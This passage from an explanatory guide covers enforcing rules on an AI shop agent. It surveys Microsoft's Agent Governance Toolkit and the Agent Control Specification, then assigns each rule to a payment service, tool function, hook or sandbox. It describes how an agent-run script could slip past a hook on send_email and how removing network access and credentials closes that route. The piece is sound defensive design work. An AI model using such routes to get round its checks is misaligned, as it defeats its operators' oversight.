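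*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent guide, notes that the toolkit enforces its rules in Python middleware, not in the operating system, and that its documentation recommends separate containers for stronger isolation. The toolkit also includes a security gateway for MCP tool servers, so the shop could check its own tools in middleware and the payment company's server at the gateway. Microsoft similarly offers its trust-label checks in both places, with FIDES as middleware and an experimental gateway for tool servers.

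The Agent Control Specification, a newer part of the toolkit, separates the policy from the code that enforces it. A developer writes the rules once and lists the points in the agent loop where they apply. In Microsoft's example, Python and JavaScript programs load the same file and both block an email to an outside recipient. The rules could be reused in a different framework, but the code that supplies the facts might need to be rewritten. The specification stores no state, so the harness has to pass in everything a rule needs, such as earlier tool calls or existing approvals. If a new harness leaves out earlier refunds, the same rule may allow too many.

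### Dividing the rules among the places

These arguments suggest a way to allocate each rule. The developer lists the facts that the rule needs, finds the places where those facts come from a source that neither the model nor the customer can alter, and chooses whichever of those places is hardest to avoid. For the shop, this gives the following division:

| Rule | Facts it needs | Place |
|---|---|---|
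| Refunds must not exceed the original charge | payment records | payment service |
| The customer must own the order | login and order records | `issue_refund` |
| Refunds above $100 need approval | a supervisor's signed decision | `issue_refund`, with a hook that pauses the run |
| Tickets must be screened and redacted | text on its way to the model | hook |
| Scripts may contact only approved addresses | network connections | sandbox or operating system |

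Checking a rule a second time in a hook can still be worthwhile. When the payment service refuses a refund, the model may receive only an error code, whereas a hook can return the reason, such as a missing customer identity. The hook and `issue_refund` should then call the same `check_refund` function, because if each had its own version, somebody would eventually change the limit in one and forget the other.

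The method is awkward when only the harness has the facts a check needs. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to email Maria after reading her neighbour's ticket in the same run. The mail service has no record of what the agent has read, so the check has to go in a hook on `send_email`. But a script can avoid that hook, and the same script might be able to read the neighbour's ticket and send the email itself.

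Moving the check to a gateway would help only a little. The harness could sign a list of the tickets it had read and attach it to every email, but the list would omit any ticket that a script had taken straight from the database.

The shop would do better to close the other routes first. If scripts have no network access and no credentials for the database or the mail service, every email has to go through `send_email`, and the hook covers them all.

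The shop could also replace the rule with one the database can enforce, by giving each run a credential that opens only the tickets of the customer concerned. The neighbour's ticket would then never enter the conversation. But the agent could no longer resolve a case in which the carrier had swapped two neighbours' parcels, so a member of staff would have to handle it.
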